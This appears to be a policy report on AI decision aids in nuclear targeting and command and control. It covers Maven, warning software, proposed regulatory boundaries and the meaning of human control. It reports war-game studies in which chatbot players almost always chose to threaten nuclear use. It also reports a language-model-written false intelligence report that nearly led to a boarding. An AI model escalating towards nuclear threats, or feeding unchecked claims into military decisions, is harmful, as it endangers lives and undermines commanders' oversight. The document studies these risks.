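# Human control, predictability, traceability and transparency of AI decision aids in nuclear targeting

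## Nuclear targeting and the AI systems that advise on it

Nuclear targeting means deciding what a state's nuclear weapons would strike, which weapon would strike each target, and how the order would reach the crews who carry it out. In the United States, Strategic Command (STRATCOM) does most of this work. It writes the plans for nuclear war and would direct the bombers, silo-based missiles and missile-carrying submarines used in one. Only the president can order these forces to fire or to stop. Armed forces already use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets for conventional weapons, and senior American officers want related software for the warning, planning and communications that support nuclear decisions.

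The outline of the process is public, but the contents of the war plans and much of the launch procedure are secret. STRATCOM's stated mission is to deter "strategic attack", which includes more than nuclear attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's 2024 definition also covers non-nuclear attacks with grave consequences and "strategic-level effect".

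### Authority, machinery and the "always/never" demand

Specialists separate the authority to use nuclear weapons from the machinery that serves it. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces by the head of state and the commanders below. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means: the sensors, computers, links and staff through which leaders exercise that authority. The retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions that make up NC2 in American doctrine:

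- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces and weapons.
- Planning: writing and changing the plans for using them.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that precede an order.
- Force direction: carrying out the decision, including a decision to end an attack or disable a weapon.

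AI could enter any one of these without entering the others, so saying only that "AI is in NC3", or that it is not, gives a reader very little information. NC3 also consists of many systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100, by Shanahan's count, and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), cites an estimate of more than 200 across the armed forces. Most of them are dual-capable, meaning they serve both conventional and nuclear missions.

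All of this machinery has to meet a requirement that specialists call "always/never", meaning that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off or launch otherwise. Gen. Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until 2025, described the requirement in practical terms, saying that NC3 lets the command know when to shoot, know that the order is authentic and "know when to stop".

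The "always" and "never" requirements conflict. Spare communication links, forces on alert and fast procedures all serve "always", but each adds a way for an error or an impostor to cause a launch. Codes, locks and repeated checks serve "never", but each could delay or block a genuine order. Warning software involves the same conflict. A program that watches for missile launches reports one when it detects heat above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faint launches but also causes more false alarms from fires and reflections, and raising it does the reverse. Better software can reduce both missed launches and false alarms, but somebody still has to choose a threshold for any given program, and that choice favours either "always" or "never".

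### What an AI decision aid is

An AI decision aid, which military writers also call a decision-support system, is software that uses AI to inform or recommend a military decision but does not apply force. An example is a program that uses a recognition model to mark a missile launcher on a satellite image and then puts it third on a list of targets. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. For example, a drone could use the same recognition model to search an area for launchers and attack the first one it detects.

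The distinction identifies who or what applies force, but not how much the software contributes to the choice. A commander who picks one of three strike options offered by the software has made a decision, but could not pick an option the software left out.

Several kinds of software are called AI here. The oldest follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a second primer from the same institute, states that planners have historically preferred such systems for nuclear work because people can follow and verify the systems' reasoning. The newer kinds mostly learn from data.

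**Image recognition.** Engineers train a model on many labelled pictures until it can identify the same kinds of objects, such as vehicles or aircraft, in new pictures.

Data fusion software combines reports from different sensors into one picture. For instance, it has to work out whether a radar track and a flash of heat come from the same missile. It can use fixed rules, learned models or both.

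**Optimisation** programs search a large set of possible arrangements for the one that scores best on a measure their designers have chosen, which may not be the best by other measures. Ten weapons and ten targets already allow more than 3.6 million one-to-one pairings, and a real plan must also account for ranges, timings and routes.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise reports, answer questions about them and draft plans. Shanahan judged in 2025 that even the most advanced models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions.

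### Maven, the best documented example

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System uses all four of these in conventional war, and officials have described it more openly than any comparable tool. Its predecessor, Project Maven, began in April 2017 with image recognition alone. According to Lawfare, a Pentagon official paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The demonstration, which put a white dot on the screen wherever a certain object appeared, won the approval of Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. Google did the early engineering but withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees, according to Defense One (2026), and the software company Palantir took over. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the present system with technology companies in a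 series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

The corps wanted to replace a slow manual routine. Staff collected data, processed it, sought permission to fire, matched a munition to the target and granted the permission, often moving information between programs by hand. The goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, which reported on the CSET study.

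Maven now covers most of the targeting chain, which consists of collecting intelligence, choosing a target, matching a weapon to it, approving the strike and assessing the result. A specialist interviewed by Al-Monitor (2026) called Maven "essentially an overlay" that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery and information about enemy and friendly troops. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes at length from a Pentagon demonstration. The software shows a detection on a map. With a few mouse clicks, the user turns it into a nominated target and passes it to a tool that generates courses of action, in which AI helps to choose a weapon. The user can then move directly to the strike. The presenter said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems. The Pentagon's AI chief gave a similar range, "six, eight, ten", in *Maven is becoming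 the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Other components assess damage after a strike, and by March 2026 Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude, as Defense One reported.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026, ten times what was possible before. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes officials who gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days and said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. In March the deputy secretary of defense directed that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget. These numbers come from people who run or favour the programme. They are good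 evidence of pace, but they do not show that each target was the right one, as the strike on a school at Minab in the same war made clear.

Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to strike. By that account, Maven is a decision aid. But Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, drawing on conversations with Palantir staff, writes that users can automate parts of the company's platform to the point where a person approves a target and the software does the rest of the linking from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. In such an arrangement, only the approval separates the system from an autonomous weapon, so human control depends on what the soldier knows and has time to consider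 before giving it.

### What aids could do in the nuclear chain

Nuclear planners go through similar steps with much less practice, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The whole process might have to fit into minutes if the president had to decide on a response before incoming missiles landed. In a slower crisis, it could take days or weeks.

#### Planning

In peacetime, civilian officials in the Pentagon lead the writing of guidance on when and how the United States might use nuclear weapons, and STRATCOM turns that guidance into plans. Adm. Richard Correll, now STRATCOM's commander, described this process before his confirmation, in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Planners select targets, assign weapons, and work out flight paths and support. They do this in advance because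 nobody can design a nuclear attack from scratch in 15 minutes.

However, prepared plans become outdated as mobile launchers move and the planner's own forces suffer losses, and a president may want an option that no plan contains. Adaptive planning means revising a plan, or building a new one, during the crisis. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review listed it among the essential functions of NC3. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to change adaptive planning most by continuously generating, comparing and reordering strike options as intelligence arrives, which would use both optimisation and data fusion.

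Cotton wanted something more modest, at least in public. In November 2024 he said that if the president asked for a course of action, he would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects this and other remarks by officers. Cotton was talking about planning and staff efficiency, and he denied that STRATCOM had, or ever would have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. But staff will have scrutinized an option less if it arrives in two minutes rather than two hours, unless they use the time saved to check it.

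#### Warning and assessment

Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars then track the missile in flight. Software compares the readings with preset thresholds and escalates those that exceed them. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert in the American system requires detection by at least two independent types of sensor. The alert goes to command centres, where officers compare it with other sources before passing it upward. Space Command manages the sensors, the joint US-Canadian command NORAD issues warning of attack on North America, and STRATCOM is separately responsible for assessing missile threats.

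This step has long used automation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing early-warning systems semi-automated. Mishra and Reiner describe rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory and sends the result to human operators to validate. They also cite NORAD's Pathfinder, a newer tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Before Pathfinder, the data was in separate systems and no operator could view it all at once.

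Learned models might also separate real warheads from decoys, reduce false alarms or confirm a threat sooner. But requiring two sensors to confirm a threat protects against error only while their readings remain independent. If a single model processes both sensor streams before a person looks at either, one flaw in the model could corrupt both readings, and the operator would see two confirmations when there was really only one.

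#### Advice to the president

The next step is a conversation, which TWZ says would have to happen within tens of minutes at best after the detection of an incoming attack, and perhaps much less. Correll told the Senate he thought military advice on using strategic forces should weigh the president's objectives, the state of the forces, the consequences of using them and of holding back, the effect on the vital interests of the country and its allies, and the law of armed conflict. Software can supply facts for some of these, such as which forces are ready or an estimate of the damage from a given option. The president's objectives and the country's vital interests are matters of political judgment that sensors can't measure.

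According to Saltini and colleagues, command centres at STRATCOM and NORAD already have software that presents leaders with options and their consequences, as well as automated reporting on the readiness of nuclear forces. Saltini and colleagues do not establish that the software uses learned models. Cotton said in October 2024 that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". In his November talk, he named intelligence products and the status of his own forces as areas where AI could save time.

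Output from a language model could enter at this step without anyone present knowing. An analyst outside the nuclear commands might use a model to summarise reports, and the summary might end up in a briefing. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of such tools in assessments that support nuclear options.

#### The order and its execution

After a decision, the order has to reach the crews in a form they can recognise as genuine. Saltini and colleagues describe software that composes the authenticated message once a human has decided. The links that carry it would be under attack, perhaps by jamming or nuclear explosions. A message might have a hundred possible paths, some of them compromised. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2025 that no human operator could pick out the fastest and safest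 one, and so "AI has to be part of that".

A routing program of this kind could delay or lose a valid order, including an order to stop, by choosing a bad path. It is therefore directly relevant to the "always" half of the demand, even though it selects no targets and gives no advice about war.

Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person authorises the action, because AI is only as good as its data and corrupted data might go unnoticed. Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara, speaking on the same panel, promised that a human, specifically the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon. His assurance concerns the final decision, whereas Neuman's applies to the information moving through the network, where there are far more steps to supervise and less agreement about what supervising them involves.

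#### Afterwards, and between crises

A commander who has launched a strike needs to know what it did before advising on another. Fusing images and other sensor data could speed up that assessment, as Maven's damage-assessment component does for conventional strikes. The least contentious use of AI is routine maintenance. Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force described tools that would use past data to predict when equipment needs maintenance, so that the network has fewer unexpected interruptions. An error could still matter if it left a warning radar out of service when it was needed, but engineers would have time to check the prediction.

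### What is in use, and what is inference

Officials have become much more willing to discuss AI in nuclear forces. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention it. STRATCOM's statement to Congress in March 2025 devoted a section to it, promising to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and to keep a human in the loop wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the analysis that precedes it. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll told the command's annual symposium in 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems as it modernised its nuclear forces and NC3. In that account, Correll did not say which functions would use them.

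Outside experts disagree about AI's place in nuclear operations. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that AI had been part of nuclear operations for decades. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include rule-based warning software and Shanahan evidently has newer systems in mind. But Shanahan's claim about states' intentions was already hard to reconcile with STRATCOM's statement about "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" ("ML" is machine learning), and Correll's remarks have made it harder.

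The evidence that modern AI is already used in NC3 is weaker. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration is under way, and they point to the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. Those laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not warn of attacks or transmit orders, so the tests show official interest in the models but little about command and control. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from scattered contracts, government documents and officers' remarks that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. That may well be right, but no official has confirmed it in the terms the article uses.

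A senior Pentagon official told Harper's conference audience in September 2026 that the department was spreading Maven "to all the commands". STRATCOM is one of the combatant commands, so if the statement is taken literally, its staff have Maven or will soon get it. They could use it for conventional operations, for following a regional war, or for work that feeds nuclear planning, and the public record does not show which. A conventional aid could therefore have nuclear consequences without anyone installing it in a system labelled nuclear.

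### Other nuclear-armed states

An aid that suits the American arrangement might not suit another country's. Russia and the United States each run a vast network dating from the Cold War under a single decision-maker. In India, a Political Council under the prime minister holds authority and an Executive Council supports it. Pakistan's prime minister also heads its National Command Authority, and a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, manages nuclear matters. India and Pakistan both keep their command centres close to the seat of government and have less supporting infrastructure than Russia or the United States. Saltini and colleagues worry that this leaves single points of failure. At such a point, there would be fewer independent sources to check a faulty aid against.

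China's system is simpler and has little old hardware, so its engineers could add current software faster than American engineers, who must replace ageing parts of a network that can never go offline. How much current software China has added is not public.

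## Which uses to regulate and which to forbid

Rules on human control or record-keeping have no effect until somebody decides which software they apply to. Public debate has concentrated on the order to launch. But a conventional targeting aid such as Maven could also set off a nuclear crisis, and so could a report that an analyst wrote with a chatbot. A rule could draw its boundary in any of three places:

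- A launch-only boundary takes in the decision to use nuclear weapons and the order that carries it out.
- An inform-or-execute boundary adds everything that supplies information for that decision or helps to carry it out, including warning, planning, advice and communications.
- A crisis-wide boundary also takes in conventional aids whose output could start or widen a nuclear crisis.

A ban on AI that covers only the decision to launch has the most support and would require the least of governments. It may forbid something few leaders want anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand launch decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, can order a launch.

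The Soviet Union came closer to automation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Cold War system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If the system lost contact with the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official who operated it. A rule that "a human" must decide would have permitted Perimeter, because that official was human. Even a rule that covers only the launch decision therefore has to specify who must make that decision.

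### How a conventional strike becomes a nuclear matter

Specialists call the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces entanglement. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either kind of warhead. A radar may both track aircraft and warn of missiles, and one network may carry orders to both kinds of force. If a state attacks one of these systems to weaken its enemy's conventional forces, it also damages the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy then has to guess whether that was the purpose of the attack.

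Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that experts are most troubled by the growing difficulty of keeping nuclear targeting and escalation decisions separate from conventional ones. Targeting aids add to this difficulty because they let a force strike more targets in a day, with less attention to each. They also make hidden weapons easier to find. Shanahan (2025) warned that a state might doubt its ability to retaliate if an enemy could reliably locate its mobile launchers or submarines. Such doubts increase the incentive to strike first, even if the enemy built its tracking software for conventional war.

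In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. If he is right, such attacks do not always lead to nuclear retaliation.

### Testing the boundaries

Suppose an AI decision aid in a regional war finds a dual-capable missile launcher, labels it "conventional" and adds it to the day's target list. An officer approves the strike. But the launcher was carrying a nuclear missile, and the enemy government concludes that a campaign against its nuclear forces has begun.

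Neither the launch-only boundary nor the inform-or-execute boundary covers this aid, because nobody on the attacking side was considering nuclear use and there was no nuclear decision to inform. The crisis-wide boundary does cover it. However, if the rule applies only to targets that the software has labelled nuclear, it excludes this launcher because the software failed to label it nuclear, which is the error the rule is meant to prevent. A sounder rule would treat every launcher of a dual-capable type as nuclear until other intelligence showed otherwise.

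Better image recognition might not help, since a closed launcher can look the same whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. Identifying the warhead would require other records. According to Defense One, Maven finds potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases. An outdated entry in those databases could produce the wrong label even if the image model worked perfectly. Waiting for a check is also risky, because the launcher may be firing conventional missiles at a city in the meantime.

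**Dual-purpose radar.** The aid correctly judges that striking a radar would open the safest route for aircraft, and it recommends the strike. But the enemy also relies on the radar for warning of nuclear attack. After the strike, the enemy can't tell whether the aim was to weaken its air defences or to blind it before a nuclear attack, and it has one fewer sensor to help it find out.

Again, only the crisis-wide boundary includes the aid. One possible requirement is that the aid subtract a penalty for nuclear risk, so that each target's score is *V* − *λE*, where *V* is its military value, *E* is a rating of the nuclear risk from 0 to 1, and *λ* is the weight given to that risk. If *λ* is 100, a radar with a value of 80 and a risk of 0.5 scores 30 and ranks below a bridge with a value of 40 and no nuclear risk. If the radar's value rises to 95 as the air campaign intensifies, its score becomes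 45 and it moves back above the bridge. Under a penalty of this kind, a high enough military value will outweigh the nuclear risk. A list of excluded sites that only a named senior commander can change does not have this weakness, but it protects only the radars whose second role the attacker knows about.

Attacks on such radars do not always lead to escalation. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir in May 2024, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. A similar attack by the United States would alarm Russia more.

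**The summary for a leader.** A language model condenses 200 reports into two pages for a leader who is weighing nuclear use. The summary includes the claim that the enemy is moving warheads out of storage, but omits that the claim comes from a single source and that two other reports contradict it. The leader reads the summary and makes the decision personally.

That fully satisfies a launch-only rule. The inform-or-execute boundary covers the summary and works best in cases like this. It works less well when the text came from an analyst outside the nuclear commands and nobody at the briefing knows a model helped write it. The disclosure Shanahan wants would then have to start with that analyst, whom only the crisis-wide boundary covers.

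In a similar case in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report reportedly circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts from CNN's story that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The military discovered the error before anyone boarded. CNN could not find out what the cargo was.

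The account relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". That may overstate the danger, since a boarding might not have led to fighting. But a chatbot's mistake about nuclear material led one nuclear-armed state to move forces against a ship from another. No leader was considering using nuclear weapons, so neither of the narrower boundaries would have included the analyst's chatbot.

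The crisis-wide boundary is too broad. In a war between nuclear-armed states, almost any tool could widen a crisis, even a translation program. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give leading models to three million military and civilian staff. If a rule put the same heavy demands on every use of these models, staff would ignore it or stop working. Existing American policy, by contrast, is too narrow. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

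A government can avoid both faults by applying different rules within different boundaries. It could prohibit automation inside the launch-only boundary and impose strict requirements on everything that informs or executes a nuclear decision. It could require special checks on conventional aids only when their outputs concern another nuclear power's forces, warning sensors or nuclear material.

### Shanahan's argument about belief

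The wider boundaries depend on a claim about where the danger lies, and Shanahan has made the fullest case for it. He is no opponent of military AI. When he directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he told an audience that they would find "no stronger proponent" of it, as Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reported. Nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. By September 2026 he thought that keeping AI out of that one area would leave the larger danger in place. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, returned to his article of the year before, and the two together give this argument:

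1. A decision to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process, and many of the systems that feed the process are outside NC3.
2. AI is entering those outside systems, whether or not it enters NC3.
3. There it changes what commanders believe and shortens the time in which they act. Small errors can grow as one system's output becomes another's input.
4. Commanders will often fail to notice or correct this, especially in a crisis.
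5. Automated launch, by contrast, is a danger that governments understand and can forbid fairly easily.
6. So the most consequential risks may come from AI's influence on belief and action, more than from AI with authority over the weapons.

The first two premises are the strongest. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while it adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations. They are describing priorities, but on Shanahan's view they are also describing where the risk lies, because leaders' understanding of a crisis comes from intelligence analysis.

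The incident with the Chinese ship supports the third premise, at least for a single error that travelled from one analyst's screen to aircraft in flight. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) makes the related argument that current systems can amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Shanahan also worries about AI agents, which carry out tasks across networks with little supervision. He considers it much harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to direct it to a task.

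The fourth premise is about people, and Shanahan identifies two problems. The first is automation bias, the familiar tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The second is "epistemic capture", which he calls "more insidious and potentially more dangerous". The contrast suggests that capture is a deeper dependence. An officer with automation bias has contrary evidence and neglects it. If the officer's whole staff learns about the world through the same few models, contrary evidence may never reach anyone, and people may stop asking questions that the models' output does not prompt. Telling the officer to be more sceptical would help with automation bias but do little about epistemic capture.

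The evidence for this premise is suggestive. Defense One (2026) describes work at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew they were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gave users false confidence. Neither finding is about trained officers using a system they know well, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience. But experience helps most when people find out that they were wrong, and nuclear crises are too rare to provide much of that feedback.

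The fifth premise is weaker than it looks because, as Schwartz and Horowitz argue, some states may have a reason to automate launch. Shanahan's conclusion, which he qualifies with "may", ranks the two dangers, and the premises alone cannot establish that ranking. Errors of belief are common, but each has to get past several people before anyone fires a nuclear weapon. Automated launchers would be rare, though an error in one could be immediately catastrophic. A government could accept Shanahan's first four premises, and widen its rules accordingly, without deciding which danger is larger.

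### Keeping AI out of nuclear targeting

A complete ban would exclude AI from choosing nuclear targets, matching weapons to them and preparing the intelligence for either task. The best argument for a ban is that nuclear planners can test the software only in exercises and simulations, whereas conventional planners can check it against the results of thousands of strikes and correct it. Shanahan observed in 2025 that no exercise or simulation could capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. He thought there might be no better case for applying the precautionary principle, which requires people who want to use a risky technology to show that it is safe.

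A ban is also easier to enforce than a standard of good use. An inspector would face less argument over whether a planning system contains a learned model than over whether an officer really controls it. Permission for limited uses may also expand in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that people who defer too much to AI can slide from making the final decision to merely observing the AI's decisions. Kimball also worries that an algorithm's menu of options may leave out the inventive solution that a person would have thought of.

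Neither Kimball nor Shanahan, however, calls for a total ban. Kimball asks for binding human control over nuclear use and for automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. Shanahan expects that thorough evaluation might justify outright prohibitions in some cases, but he sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific work.

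The first argument against a ban is that AI is hard to define. A ban would have to either remove the rule-based warning programs that people already rely on or define AI so narrowly that new programs fall outside the definition. A ban covering all of NC3, not only targeting, would also end useful defensive work, such as the continuing efforts Scharre and Depp mention to use AI for the network's cybersecurity. Human planners also make mistakes, and a ban would rule out software that could catch some of them.

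The most serious objection to banning AI in nuclear targeting comes from Shanahan's argument. Such a ban would not have applied to the analyst who wrote the report about the Chinese ship. It might even do harm if leaders trusted a briefing more because the nuclear system that delivered it was officially free of AI.

Falling behind a rival, which supporters of military AI also warn against, is less of a concern in nuclear planning than in conventional war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces with which a state could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with submarines that its enemy cannot find keeps this ability even if the enemy plans faster.

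### Using AI under rules

Better warning is the most persuasive reason to use AI. Shanahan himself accepts that it could improve early warning and make detection more consistent, and a model that correctly identified a reflection might prevent a false alarm from reaching a leader. But the same model could classify a real launch as a false alarm if it looked unfamiliar. It is safer to use the model to help people question or confirm alerts than to filter which alerts they see.

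Supporters also hope that software will give the president longer to think by assessing an attack or preparing options faster. An aid that saves four minutes gives the president those minutes only if nobody uses them for something else, and commanders might instead expect the decision four minutes earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) listed the effects on decision time and stability among the key assumptions that nobody had tested against alternatives.

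A third hope is that AI could clarify how a crisis might escalate by simulating many possible enemy responses before a leader chooses. The models' behaviour in war games is a reason for caution. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) cites a preprint from King's College London in which chatbots almost always chose to threaten nuclear use. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game in which AI players acted for two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. They argue that the cause of AI escalation is unknown and could be the models' training texts or the design of the game. Until somebody establishes which, the results are poor evidence of what a human enemy would do or whether a model would push a real leader towards war. An analyst could still use such a tool to find possibilities the staff had overlooked, so long as nobody reads its forecasts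 as probabilities.

The people who developed the argument from credibility regard it as a warning. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite a devastating reply. A rational leader would back down, and the enemy knows this. Automation could make the threat more believable by removing the leader's chance to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and the general public a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin see automation as useful for deterrence, and want an American Dead Hand that would guarantee retaliation.

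Answering a survey is much easier than abandoning an ally, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is uncertain. The enemy would also have to believe that there was no hidden off switch, which is hard to prove about software. If both sides automated their threats, neither could back down after a false alarm. A more basic problem is that automation makes a threat more credible only because no person can refuse to carry it out, so a decision aid that leaves a person free to refuse doesn't add this credibility. The argument therefore supports only automated launch, which even a launch-only rule forbids.

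### Grading each use

CSIS held a debate, *PONI Live Debate*, on whether the United States should "increase its reliance on artificial intelligence to enhance decision-making" in NC3. A yes-or-no answer would treat a tool that filters warnings the same as one that lists strike options. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes a more useful division. It identifies gains in planning and predictive maintenance, but gives priority to avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgment in critical decisions.

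Regulators could make that division more precise by grading each use on three properties: the harm from an error that nobody notices, the time available for checking, and how easily people can reverse the result. Applied to four kinds of work, with planning and target selection split by circumstances, the grades might look like this:

| Use | Harm from an unnoticed error | Time to check | Reversal | Suitable rule |
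|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, such as predicting repairs | Delay, or equipment out of service | Days or weeks | Usually easy | Allow, with ordinary testing |
| Missile warning | False belief in an attack, or a missed one | Minutes | Staff can withdraw an alert, but nobody can recall a missile | Allow as an added check; never as the sole basis for an alert or for dismissing one |
| Nuclear planning in peacetime | A flawed option in the war plan | Weeks or months | Easy until a leader uses the plan | Allow, with full records and independent review |
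| Nuclear planning in a crisis | A flawed option in front of a leader | Minutes to days | Easy only before the order | Allow only if people can check each new option by another method in time |
| Conventional target selection near nuclear forces | A strike that looks like the start of a nuclear attack | Seconds to hours | None after impact | Require a separate check of the target's nuclear role and senior approval |
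| Nuclear target selection under attack | Nuclear use against the wrong target | Minutes | None | Forbid new AI recommendations |

Regulators should first set how strict the rules are according to the possible harm, then use time and reversibility to judge whether people can realistically follow them. If people can't, and the harm could include nuclear war, the only remaining choice is to forbid the use. Regulators should not add the three grades together, because very different uses can get the same total. If each property scores from 0 for safe to 2 for dangerous, a peacetime war plan might score 2 for harm and 0 for the other two, while a minor supply program might score 1 for harm, 1 for time and 0 for reversibility. Both total 2, although a mistake in the war plan could be far worse.

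Each use is graded separately, so a single product can have several grades. A program that drafts strike options in peacetime moves down the table when a crisis leaves too little time to check them, and its operators need to know in advance when to switch it off. An operation can also become irreversible partway through. In the incident with the Chinese ship, commanders could turn the aircraft around, but they could not have undone a boarding by armed Americans.

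Somebody also has to assign the grades, and the people who want a tool have a reason to describe its use as logistics. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk-assessment framework that several defence and nuclear agencies would write together, with STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office leading its implementation. STRATCOM knows the work best, but it would be helping to grade tools it wants for itself.

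## Human control: what it takes for a person to decide

Many rules would allow an AI decision aid on condition that people check its output, which assumes that they can. Human control means a person's real ability to understand, question, refuse and change what a system proposes. Formal authority to approve the proposal does not guarantee that ability. A colonel who is authorized to reject any strike option has very little control with only forty seconds and one screen to judge it.

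### Control and the terms that stand in for it

Official statements often use other terms where a reader might expect "control":

- A human in the loop authorises each action, whatever that person knows about it.
- A human on the loop watches a system that runs by itself, and can step in while it runs.
- Legal authority is the right to give or refuse an order. The American president has it over nuclear weapons however good or bad the briefing was.
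- "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the phrase in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, writes that judgment of this kind concerns a commander's capacity to weigh a technology's merits and limits. People often use the phrase interchangeably with "meaningful human control", he adds, and it is unclear how to measure either.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop talking about loops. Whether a person is in the loop depends on where somebody draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. Similarly, a president who picks from a list of nuclear options is in the loop for the choice, even if software drew up the list with nobody in the loop. The term also sets no minimum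 standard, so somebody who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as a human in the loop.

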